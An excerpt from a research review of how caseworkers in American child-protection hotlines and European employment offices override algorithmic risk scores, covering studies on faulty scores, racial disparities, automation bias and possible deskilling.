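American child-abuse hotlines take more than four million calls a year, too many for agencies to investigate them all. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania records about 15,000 of them, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A caseworker there listens to the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") or take no further action ("screen out"). The call and the write-up take 25 to 35 minutes, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). A child may be badly hurt if the caseworker wrongly screens out a family, while wrongly screening one in puts parents through a needless investigation.

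In August 2016 Allegheny County began showing caseworkers a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool draws on records about everyone named in a report, including their past contact with child protection, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health services. One model estimates the chance that the agency will place a child outside the home, and a second the chance that someone will report the child again. Each estimate becomes a number from 1 to 20, and the caseworker sees the highest number across both models and all the children. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the report a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor can still approve screening the family out.

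The score condenses hundreds of items, most of which a caseworker could look up but would struggle to weigh in half an hour. A high score is not quite advice to investigate, since a family with a long history may score 19 and already have a social worker. A caseworker can therefore sensibly disagree with a high score even when it is accurate.

### Allegheny's faulty scores

Soon after the launch, some scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of facts about a family's past. A parent with several earlier investigations could appear to have none. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until February 2019, and the caseworkers did not know about it. They could still see the correct information in the county's records.

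The county disclosed the fault, and researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed and recalculated scores for reports on which caseworkers had a choice. It excludes allegations that the law requires the county to investigate, such as sexual abuse. The study counts a displayed score as wrong if it differed from the one the same model would have produced with correct inputs, so a correct score could still have been a poor forecast.

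Most errors were small, and the displayed scores tended to be too low. The table covers cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Its last column gives the share of investigated cases in which the agency went on to provide services.

| Displayed score | Investigated | Given services after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

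Among cases with the same displayed score, caseworkers were about twice as likely to investigate when that score understated the risk. Later decisions to provide services suggest that they were usually right to worry. Even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated about as often as when they saw the mandatory label.

They were less good at resisting scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score below the top range, those with an overstated score were about as likely to lead to an investigation as those with a correct one. The mandatory label shows a modest effect. Caseworkers screened out 43% of the cases that carried it by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases that carried it. The detection rate for these labels was therefore 43%, and the false override rate was somewhere below 34%. (Some of those "false" overrides may have been good decisions,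 for the reason given above.)

In a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova repeated the analysis with regression models. They again found that caseworkers overrode mistaken scores, especially ones that were too low, but also found a slight automation bias where screening out needed a supervisor's approval. The extra work and fear of blame described earlier could produce the same result without automation bias.

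### What let caseworkers correct the scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several reasons for the caseworkers' success. The caseworkers had heard the call, and they had the family's records open and the time to read them. Many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool didn't explain its scores. A list of inputs might have shown caseworkers the zeros, but it might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records.

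Caseworkers corrected case after case without realising that the tool had a fault, and they did not need to notice an error to do so. Suppose a caseworker forms a view from the call and the records, then adjusts it slightly in light of the score. She will investigate more of the families whose scores are too low, because her view rests on the facts that the software dropped. The families benefit whether or not she notices the error. The pattern shows that caseworkers were deciding partly for themselves, but it does not show that they could recognise a faulty score.

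The caseworkers also took the score into account. After the launch, they still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but the mix of those cases changed. Among cases that would have been labelled mandatory under the correct scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

### Caseworkers who joined after the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether caseworkers who had never done the job without a score would do as well. This matters in child protection because turnover is high. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They defined senior caseworkers as those who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool launched and at least 300 after, and junior caseworkers as those who had started after the launch and handled at least 300.

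Senior caseworkers were far more likely to investigate than junior caseworkers when the score and the details of the report were the same. Junior caseworkers' decisions followed the scores more closely. This difference may reflect the lost training ground described earlier, or it could mean only that senior caseworkers were more cautious. Someone who investigates most families, whatever their score, will seem independent of the software even if she reads a file no better than a recruit.

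The faulty scores are a better test because they show what each group did when the software was wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that correcting the errors depended on experience. This is the most encouraging result for agencies that worry about recruits, but the researchers had both the displayed and the correct scores only up to July 2018, so no junior caseworker in that comparison had been at the hotline for more than two years. Recruits could also read the same records as everyone else, and had supervisors who could overrule them. Cheng and Chouldechova still advise agencies to find ways to preserve what experienced staff know.

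### Racial gaps in who gets investigated

Overrides can also change how decisions differ between racial groups. A separate team, including a different Cheng, studied this in Allegheny. In April 2022 the county told the team that the dataset had problems, including errors in identifying individual children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all their analyses on corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of children the county investigated, except in the last row, which shows the share it would have investigated if it had followed the scores automatically.

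| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues emphasise the last two rows, which show that caseworkers' decisions had a much smaller racial gap than the tool's would have had. The first two rows, which are just as informative, show that the gap hardly changed when the tool arrived, so caseworkers mostly prevented the software from adding to an existing disparity. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the launch made little difference to racial disparities.

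The last row describes a policy that nobody proposed, under which the county would have investigated 58% of all the children, a higher share than it investigated in either group. The figures also can't show how much of any gap was unjustified, because that depends on which children were in danger.

In the original analysis, the tool was more accurate than the caseworkers, at 51.0% to 46.5%, but the correction changed those figures to 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the caseworkers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it scores both on the tool's targets, and their interviews suggested that caseworkers were aiming at something else.

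### A randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records are a better measure because they don't depend on what the child-protection agency decides. Grimon and Mills used them to evaluate a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties, in a 17-month trial that began in November 2020 and covered 4,681 children.

Teams of about five caseworkers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Someone read out the hotline report, and then a supervisor usually looked up the score. For a randomly chosen comparison group of families, the screen showed no score. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again, so teams never saw scores for the comparison group, except for 80 children whose family arrangements changed. When a score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases.

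The score used past records to estimate the chance that the agency would remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The tool used nothing from the current report, so a newly reported bruise would worry the team but not change the score, much as the employer's letter did not change Mr Tobin's.

Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in 15. The evidence is somewhat stronger for an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect. The index was lower by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change. The largest reduction was in the worst 1% of cases, which were 60% less common, but Grimon and Mills had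 not planned that comparison in advance.

Their results on disparities are much less certain. When teams did not have the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls suffered more harm than other children. Those gaps shrank by half or more when teams had the score, but the changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported that they were, an error Grimon and Mills traced to how they had used a statistics program. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

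### Why the teams with scores did better

The number of investigations and the share involving high-scoring children both stayed the same, so an increase in investigations of high-scoring children does not explain the result. The teams were choosing different children for reasons that the score did not capture.

The main evidence comes from the children whom the teams decided not to investigate. Since nobody visited them, a difference in their later hospital visits should reflect which children the teams had chosen to investigate. The children left out came to less harm when the team had seen a score. Among the children who were visited, investigators found injuries on about 11% when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

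The best evidence on whether overrides were right comes from children who had the top score of 20 but were not investigated. When the team had not seen the score, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When the team had seen it and screened them out anyway, the index was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Teams that knowingly overrode a very high score seem to have screened out the right children, although this comparison rests on small numbers.

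Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new report fitted with it. Notes from the meetings lend this some support. Teams with a score were about four percentage points more likely to mention custody, to mention siblings, and to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits came almost entirely from complicated reports, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty. This is thin evidence about what people were thinking, though. A computer model's predictions, based on the notes, of whether a team had seen a score were only slightly better than chance, and Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's past.

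They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the software, selecting children by score alone did no better than the teams that used the score as they saw fit. Bainbridge's objection, that people can't usefully check a machine that outperforms them, seems weaker here because the teams had important information that the software lacked. The county had deliberately limited the tool's information, and caseworkers had learned in training what it left out.

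The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a New Zealand research group, built the tool, carried out the random assignment and supplied the scores. Its multiple roles are less worrying because it did not judge the results, the main outcomes came from hospitals, and Grimon and Mills had registered their plans in advance.

### Mornings with a score and afternoons without

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a draft study of a large county in the western United States, reports a less favourable result. The county introduced a score in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see it in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Caseworkers signed up for these meetings several times a month, so the pool of people making decisions was much the same with and without the score.

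Haim and Vaithianathan report that morning teams investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the remaining cases to informal assessment instead of formal investigation. They found little change for high-risk families. The effects were small and faded over the following months, even though teams consulted the score more and more often.

The draft offers three possible explanations for the closing gap, without choosing between them: caseworkers may have learned from the tool, they may have looked at the score without letting it influence them, or the tool may have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic. These explanations have very different implications for skill. If caseworkers had learned from the tool, their unaided afternoon decisions would also have moved towards the scores. If they had stopped letting the scores influence them, their morning decisions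 would have drifted back to what they were before. If the tool had become less accurate, its scores would have become worse at predicting which children the agency later removed.

The first explanation is also hard to reconcile with another part of the draft. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that caseworkers probably did not learn from the tool during the study, because each of them used it only occasionally. The afternoon comparison depends on this, since learning would have contaminated it. But if caseworkers did not learn from the tool, they can hardly have absorbed its predictions.

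A more serious problem is that the study couldn't make the comparison described in its methods section, of how much morning and afternoon decisions each changed after the launch. The county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which earlier decisions teams made in the morning, and the comparison was impossible according to the draft's own list of limitations. The study therefore mostly contrasts mornings with afternoons after the launch, and these differed in other ways, such as who had reported the family. Morning teams also screened in 48% of cases overall and afternoon teams 37%, so any reduction depends on which records the analysis includes and how it adjusts them.

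The draft's tables also conflict, with one linking use of the score to fewer repeat reports within two years and another linking it to more. The headline figure of about 130,000 observations is misleading because the main estimates of what happened when teams used the score cover only 6,845.

Vaithianathan has a stake in the result, because she and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, and she has also worked on Allegheny's. The draft doesn't say who built this county's tool, though its description of the tool is very similar to that of the one in the trial. Someone who builds such tools has little reason to exaggerate how quickly their effects fade, which makes that finding somewhat more credible. Her stake matters more for the draft's advice that agencies could presume every high-risk report needs an investigation and make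 teams give reasons for disagreeing.

Haim and Vaithianathan support this advice by showing that the scores predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did. But a team may leave a high-scoring child alone because it judges that another investigation would achieve nothing, and predicting removals doesn't test that judgement. Grimon and Mills have stronger evidence on this point. They looked at harm to children instead and saw little to gain from making teams follow the score more closely.

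### When teams dismiss a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 team meetings held in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Unlike statistics on decisions, transcripts can show whether a team considered a score or merely read it out. The teams discussed 207 reports, and the county had randomly chosen which teams could see the scores.

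Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and found the middle of the range useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen showed how often the agency removed children with each score, which could have helped explain the 12, but nobody discussed those percentages.

Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched what the team already thought. This is a weakness in how teams check the tool. A family with no official history gets a low score largely because the tool has little data on them, and a team already inclined to screen the family out may treat that score as support.

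When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed a score would be 8, learned it was 15 and decided to "stick with 8". The usual complaints were that the tool relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to particular facts such as drinking, or had no information about the family's present circumstances.

Many of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the current report, and in four cases teams screened a family out because it was already getting help. Other objections rested on guesswork. Caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the tool did not use them. Their three hours of training on the tool had not covered its technical details, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials. A caseworker who is wrong about which data a tool uses can confidently override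 it for a bad reason, and she may also trust its score to reflect information that it leaves out.

Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both, a team had planned to screen out a family but looked further because the score was high (16 in one case and 20 in the other). Both changes fit the earlier prediction about blame, since a needless visit is easier to defend than a missed case of abuse. In another meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision to screen out "because of the score".

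The timing of the score may help explain why it had so little influence. Douglas County told teams to reach an initial view before they looked at the score, while the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw it before they began their discussion. A team that has already made up its mind is less likely to be swayed by the score, whether it is right or wrong. The two counties differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. It suggests that asking caseworkers to decide first, which looked promising in the laboratory, could deprive an agency of some of the benefit that Grimon and Mills found.

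### How long the studies followed caseworkers

| Study | Time covered after launch | Evidence about individual caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 17 months | None |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | About three years, with correct scores for the first 20 months | Senior and junior staff compared |
| Stapleton and colleagues | About two years | None |
| Grimon and Mills | 17 months | None, because teams decided together |
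| Haim and Vaithianathan | About 20 months | Supervisors identified, but their skill not measured |
| Eiermann and colleagues | An early phase | None across meetings |

None of these studies tested the same caseworkers' skill at the start and again later. Cheng and Chouldechova came closest, but they compared two groups of staff over the same period, which can't show whether either group got better or worse. Eiermann and colleagues could tell speakers apart within a meeting, often by their clothes, but could not track them from one meeting to the next. Grimon and Mills identify how such tools affect caseworkers' competence as a question for longer studies.

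Their trial did produce 17 months of unaided decisions, because teams had no score for the comparison group. Harm fell by similar amounts for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the trial. It did not fall for the last quarter, perhaps because those children had less time to appear in hospital records. But these results measure how much the score helped, which could stay steady even if teams achieved less both with and without it.

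These counties are unusual because caseworkers in the two Colorado trials and in the western county still decided some cases without a score, so they kept practising the unaided judgment that an agency might fear losing. Allegheny is a better guide to ordinary use, since its caseworkers saw a score for more than nine reports in ten. But the evidence that they could correct the tool's errors ends in July 2018, less than two years after the county began using it, when many could still remember working without it.

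## Field studies in employment services

Employment offices find out within months whether the people they help have found work, so researchers can check caseworkers' decisions sooner than in child protection. Many offices use profiling software, which predicts how long someone will be unemployed or sorts people into groups that get different support. A caseworker then decides whether to offer the person a programme, such as coaching or training, or leave them to look for work alone. By 2019, roughly a third of OECD countries had profiling tools.

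An accurate profile can still lead to the wrong decision. A man who will probably be out of work for a year may gain nothing from a course, while a woman who would find a job in six months might need only three with some coaching. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, contrasts this with pretrial detention, which prevents the most misconduct among the defendants most likely to commit it. An employment office may have to choose between the people most at risk of staying unemployed and those who would benefit most from help, and the software usually ranks them only by risk.

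### How Poland computed its profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, leaked ministry documents show that profile I was meant for the most employable and profile III for the least. People in profile I could use job placement and a few other services. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, but could lose all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate. Those in profile III did not have to look for work, but they had no right to the regular programmes, and the special programmes open to them hardly existed.

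A court ruling forced the ministry to disclose the formula. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) compares the formula with the law behind it. The software used 24 questions. It filled in eight from the person's registration, and the caseworker answered the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to place. The points counted towards either "distance from the labour market" or "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". The software added them up, multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries between the profiles.

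One question was what the person could do to improve their chances of finding work. Under the ministry's handbook, every fixed answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" counted as a good sign, including working without a contract, although Polish law requires a written one.

The boundaries between profiles mattered more than any single question. The ministry adjusted the formula until it put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others. It expected that change to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody had estimated how likely people in each profile were to find work, or what help they needed. The results also missed the targets. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the actual shares as 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in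 profile III.

Mr Tobin's flag was wrong because of a fact about his wages, but a profile in the Polish system depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted in each group. The statute required help "appropriate" to each person's needs, so a caseworker could reasonably override a profile even when the software had computed it correctly. Nobody could calculate the share of wrong profiles she caught without first deciding what each person needed.

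### Why Polish caseworkers rarely overrode them

Caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, who take the figure from earlier research and don't say which years it covers. Some sources give the rate as under 1%. Both could be right if the lower figure covers a shorter period, but "under 4%" is the safer estimate for the system as a whole.

Neither figure includes the overrides that caseworkers made quietly. They sometimes chose questionnaire answers to get the profile they wanted, as Spanish police officers could do with VioGén. According to Niklas, many caseworkers let the computer decide, some treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

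Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why caseworkers who criticised the tool were still reluctant to overrule it. They point to policy and office conditions, as well as the quiet workarounds.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which people supervise software. She groups the causes in Poland under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The other Polish research suggests what might belong in each group.

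Policy includes the rule that caseworkers had to justify a profile only if it differed from the software's, and the ministry's reasons for profiling. Local job centres had not answered to the ministry since 2000, and profiling gave it back some control over who received help. Organisation covers working conditions and managers. The EDPS reported that some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Professionalism probably includes how far a caseworker regards the decision as hers to make. Technology includes the software's hidden scoring, which made it hard for a caseworker to tell which answer had put someone in profile III.

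Most of these causes would restrain a highly skilled caseworker as much as an unskilled one, so the low override rate is weak evidence of deskilling. Overriding may also have seemed pointless, because moving someone from profile III to profile II gave them only the right to apply for a programme, and in 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any programme.

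Caseworkers were also unlikely to hear about mistakes. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the system used. The ruling was not based on how well caseworkers had supervised the system.

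### Sweden's near-random meetings

Swedish caseworkers overrode their software far more often, and Rambjer estimated whether they were right to. She studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The software used 26 pieces of information to predict whether someone would find work within six months without help. Caseworkers saw only a category: search alone, get job-search assistance from a private firm, or get more intensive support. Rambjer grouped the last two as "a programme".

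The tool was not very good. The agency found that it predicted outcomes correctly 68% of the time, compared with 57% for random guessing. It relied heavily on facts about a person's postcode area, and its training data were unreliable. When staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% mentioned a job or course missing from the register.

Caseworkers were not entirely free to overrule the system. They needed a committee's approval to move someone into job-search assistance from either of the other categories, and the agency strongly advised them against moving people out of it. A caseworker who thought someone needed only a little coaching could therefore offer intensive support on her own authority, but needed the committee's approval to offer the coaching.

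Rambjer mainly measures how many of the people whom caseworkers left to search alone found full-time work within six months. If caseworkers give programmes to those who need them most, the people left over should do well. To judge the software in the same way, she needs the same outcome for the people it would have left to search alone. Caseworkers sent some of those people to programmes, so their outcomes without one are missing, just as outcomes on release are missing for defendants whom a judge detains.

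Rambjer gets round this problem by using the agency's booking process. A job seeker picks a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker will take it, and the agency then assigns the meetings in no particular order. Caseworkers therefore see similar mixes of people, which she confirmed by comparing the job seekers' age, education and other characteristics. The following example uses invented figures to show how the method works.

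1. A caseworker leaves 90% of her job seekers to search alone, and 56% of those find work.
2. The software scores everyone, so Rambjer can find the cut-off at which it would also have left 90% to search alone. She then looks at everybody above that cut-off, whichever caseworker they met.
3. Some caseworkers were stricter than others with this group. Where caseworkers left 90% of the group to search alone, 59% of those people found work. Where they left 95%, the figure was 58%.
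4. Extending that line to 100% gives 57%, which is her estimate for the whole group if nobody in it had gone to a programme. The software would have beaten this caseworker by one percentage point.

The last step assumes that the line stays straight where there are no caseworkers to observe. Rambjer also tried curved lines. When she instead assumed the best and then the worst about every missing outcome, the range was too wide to be very useful. The method also requires that caseworkers affect people's chances only through this decision. That is plausible in Sweden, because private firms and other bodies run most of the programmes and a separate unit checks whether people are looking for work.

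The table shows how much better each way of choosing did than choosing at random, when each left the same share of people to search alone.

| Who chooses | Gain over random choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The software's original ranking | 2.8 |
| The software with the agency's cut-offs | 1.8 |
| Caseworkers | 0.5 |

Caseworkers' overrides therefore made targeting by need 1.3 percentage points worse than the recommendations they saw. Only about 20% of caseworkers beat the software, although 71% beat random choice. (One sentence in Rambjer's paper has caseworkers doing worse than random, but her other figures add up only if they did slightly better.)

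The agency's officials had already done similar damage before any caseworker saw a recommendation. Their cut-offs gave more help to people who had been unemployed for longer, at the expense of newly unemployed people with poor prospects, and this made outcomes one percentage point worse.

Caseworkers departed from 13.5% of all recommendations, but they did so far more often when the recommendation was a programme (54%) than when it was to let the person search alone (about 9%). The 54% may exaggerate how often they disagreed, because the agency did not record the final decision directly. Rambjer often had to infer it from whether the person started a programme within three months, so a case could count as an override if the caseworker agreed to intensive support but the person never started.

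### Poor judgement or different aims

Rambjer doubts that caseworkers did worse only because they predicted badly. Some of her evidence comes from the reasons caseworkers had to give for moving people out of job-search assistance. The table compares those people's job-finding rate with the average she estimates for all job seekers, 55.6%.

| Caseworker's reason for leaving the person to search alone | People | Difference from average (percentage points) |
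|---|---|---|
| Has a job, or will start one soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Has a good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already gets help through a former employer and union | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

Rambjer relies on the second row. The software had marked these people as needing help, yet they found work more often than the average job seeker, so caseworkers could apparently recognise some of its errors. But this doesn't show that they predicted as well as the software in their other cases. They had to justify these overrides, which may have made them more careful, and follow-up meetings gave them more time. Another breakdown in the paper, based on only 69 overrides of this kind, shows much weaker results, and Rambjer calls the evidence suggestive.

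The other rows give better evidence about caseworkers' aims. Company directors and people already getting help elsewhere were officially ineligible, so a caseworker who left them to search alone was applying a rule that the software didn't take into account. Those who declined a programme had very poor prospects. Caseworkers could have insisted that they take part, at the risk of a benefit sanction, but the agency also told caseworkers to consider people's preferences. Rambjer's measure counts all of these cases as failures to target need, although many of the caseworkers were doing as the agency had asked. However, the five reasons cover only about one in seven overrides, and caseworkers gave no reasons when they added people to programmes.

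Caseworkers may also have been trying to choose the people who would benefit most, but they don't seem to have succeeded. Rambjer estimates that the share of people who find full-time work within six months is 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker who overrides at the average rate than for one who never overrides. People on a course have less time to look for jobs, which could lower the six-month figure, but leaving out those still on a programme changed the result only slightly. After twelve months the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though she had data for less than half of the people. Some programmes may take more than a year to help people find work.

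Caseworkers' overrides narrowed the gap in programme placements between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The software recommended programmes for 16% of immigrants and 7% of Swedish-born people, a larger difference than their chances of finding work justified. Caseworkers gave programmes to 15% of immigrants and 13% of Swedish-born people, closing most of the gap by giving programmes to more Swedish-born people. Employment then fell slightly among Swedish-born people and did not clearly change among immigrants.

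The caseworkers who outperformed the software had similar lengths of service and similar pay to the rest, but they overrode it less often. This doesn't support the idea that long-serving staff make better supervisors. It doesn't rule out deskilling either, because the study covers only one year, soon after the tool arrived, and every caseworker saw a recommendation in every case. In April 2023, after the study, the agency introduced a new tool with 75% accuracy and began letting caseworkers override it in any direction without approval.

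### Forecasts in Fribourg

A trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg recorded what caseworkers thought before they saw the software's output. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses data on 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and on their 86 caseworkers. After the first meeting with each person, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation and job search, and forecast how long they would be unemployed. The software then made its own forecast, which the caseworker saw for only a random half of her cases, so the same caseworker's cases can be compared with and without it.

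The canton wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of long unemployment and support them early, but caseworkers who saw the forecasts gave more attention to people who already had good prospects. When the software predicted 90 days of unemployment or less, showing caseworkers the forecast made a second meeting within a month about six percentage points more likely. The share of these people in work within three months was also about seven points higher, with no sign that they had settled for worse jobs. People with long forecasts got no extra meetings, though they did not clearly get fewer either.

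The forecasts hardly deserved this influence. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. Both were poor, but a caseworker who wanted to know how long someone would be out of work would have done better to trust herself. Nor did she seem to change her mind much. About three months later, caseworkers who had seen the software's forecast had revised their own only a little more than those who hadn't. (Arni and Körtner could check this in just over a third of the cases.)

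They attribute this to a change in what caseworkers could expect to be blamed for once there was a forecast. Supervisors in Swiss employment offices track figures such as how quickly people return to work, and discuss them with staff. Without a forecast, a caseworker can put a long spell of unemployment down to a difficult case. That excuse is weaker if the software predicted 80 days and the person is still unemployed after 150.

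Arni and Körtner express this as a deadline. Let $p$ be the software's forecast, $b$ the number of days the caseworker expects without extra effort, and $\kappa$ the leeway her supervisor allows. To meet the deadline, she has to shorten the spell by the share

$$e = 1 - \frac{\kappa p}{b}$$

Suppose the supervisor allows no leeway, so $\kappa = 1$, and the forecast is 80 days. A caseworker who expects 100 days has to cut the unemployment spell by 20%, which a few more meetings might achieve. If she expects 300 days, she has to cut it by 73% and may decide that she can't meet the deadline. If the forecast is 150 days and she expects 100, she can relax. Effort is therefore likely to go mainly to people whom both the software and the caseworker expect to find work soon.

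The results partly fit the model. Showing caseworkers the software's forecast made an early second meeting about 13 percentage points more likely when both the software and the caseworker forecast 90 days or less. It made no difference when the software forecast 90 days or less but the caseworker expected three to six months. When the caseworker expected more than six months, the increase was about six points, although the model predicts little response. That estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence against the model.

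When caseworkers hadn't seen the software's forecast, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly. This counts against the simpler explanation that caseworkers always favour easy cases. The main weakness of the reputation account is that it assumes supervisors saw the forecasts, or at least that caseworkers thought they did, which the trial didn't test. Caseworkers may also have believed that early meetings help most when people are nearly employable, but Arni and Körtner had no data on such beliefs.

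As discussed earlier, a caseworker could protect herself from blame by accepting a recommendation. Fribourg's forecasts included no recommendations, so caseworkers there could not protect themselves this way, and the forecasts may have exposed them to blame instead. Caseworkers also had nothing to override, since they were free to disregard every forecast. An agency would therefore have had no log of accepted and rejected recommendations in which to look for automation bias.

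### The Swiss pilot that caseworkers ignored

In an earlier Swiss experiment, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner gave some caseworkers, but not others, a tool that recommended programmes for unemployed people. According to Rambjer's summary of their 2006 paper, caseworkers with the tool mostly did not follow its advice, and the people they served were no more or less likely to find work than those served by caseworkers without it.

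This was not necessarily bad supervision, because the caseworkers may have protected people from poor advice. Too few people received the recommended programmes to establish whether the advice was poor. Still, the result shows that automation bias is not inevitable when an office installs software.

The difference from Fribourg may come from what caseworkers had at stake. Advice about programmes is easy to ignore if nobody checks whether staff followed it, whereas a forecast can become a standard for judging their results. Most of Fribourg's caseworkers refused to fill in the tool's questionnaire at first, and took part reliably only after their supervisors had made it almost compulsory, so they were not naturally more obedient.

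### When freedom to override makes decisions worse

Counting overrides could mislead a regulator about how well caseworkers supervise an automated system. Data protection regulators have warned that frequent agreement is a sign of token review, and by that measure Sweden's caseworkers, who overrode 13.5% of recommendations, did better than Poland's, who overrode fewer than 4%. But the Swedish overrides made targeting by need slightly worse, so staff there should have deferred more. In Poland, more overrides might have brought people's help closer to what the law required.

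The Swedish agency could have responded by forbidding overrides. That would have improved its targeting on average in 2022, but it would also have sent people who were about to start a job to job-search coaching. Caseworkers would also have stopped getting practice at overruling the software while the agency relied on it, even though it was wrong in about a third of cases.

Employment services might do better to treat overrides differently depending on the reason. A caseworker could override the software freely when she knows a checkable fact that it lacks, such as that a client has signed an employment contract. If she only has a feeling that the client will cope, a colleague could review the override. This would probably catch some bad overrides, though staff would soon learn which reasons avoid review.

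Another option is to give more freedom to the fifth of caseworkers who beat the software, but they are hard to identify. The average caseworker in Rambjer's data made about 147 decisions and 20 overrides, so a few lucky or unlucky cases could move someone from one group to the other. Rambjer adjusts the estimates for chance, which is good enough for describing caseworkers as a group but not for deciding which of them to trust. Length of service would not help the agency choose either.

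An agency has to define what its decisions are for before it can call an override a mistake. The AI Act doesn't specify what supervisors should be trying to achieve when they override a system. Suppose a Swedish job seeker with poor prospects declines a programme and the caseworker accepts the refusal. The caseworker has failed if the goal is to help people according to need, but may have succeeded if the goal is to respect their wishes. She can't learn which goal her agency puts first from better training in prediction.

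## Interviews, staff surveys and tests of skill loss

The field studies in child protection and employment services did not test the same caseworkers' unaided decisions before and after years of using software. Other researchers have watched caseworkers at work or asked whether they feel less skilled, which is useful but does not measure whether their unaided decisions have become worse. The closest before-and-after tests come from medicine, where doctors can switch off an AI tool and continue the same task.

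### What caseworkers report

The most direct claim about caseworkers appears in *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from AUTO-WELF, a three-year research project in eight European countries. The researchers report that many caseworkers "experience a de-skilling" in knowledge of their own field. They observed welfare offices and held workshops with staff, but they don't say how many caseworkers experienced this or what those caseworkers meant by it.

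Caseworkers who call themselves deskilled could mean different things. One may have forgotten the benefit rules. Another may still know them well but rarely use them, because the software applies them and she spends her day explaining its letters. Only the first would struggle to overrule a wrong recommendation.

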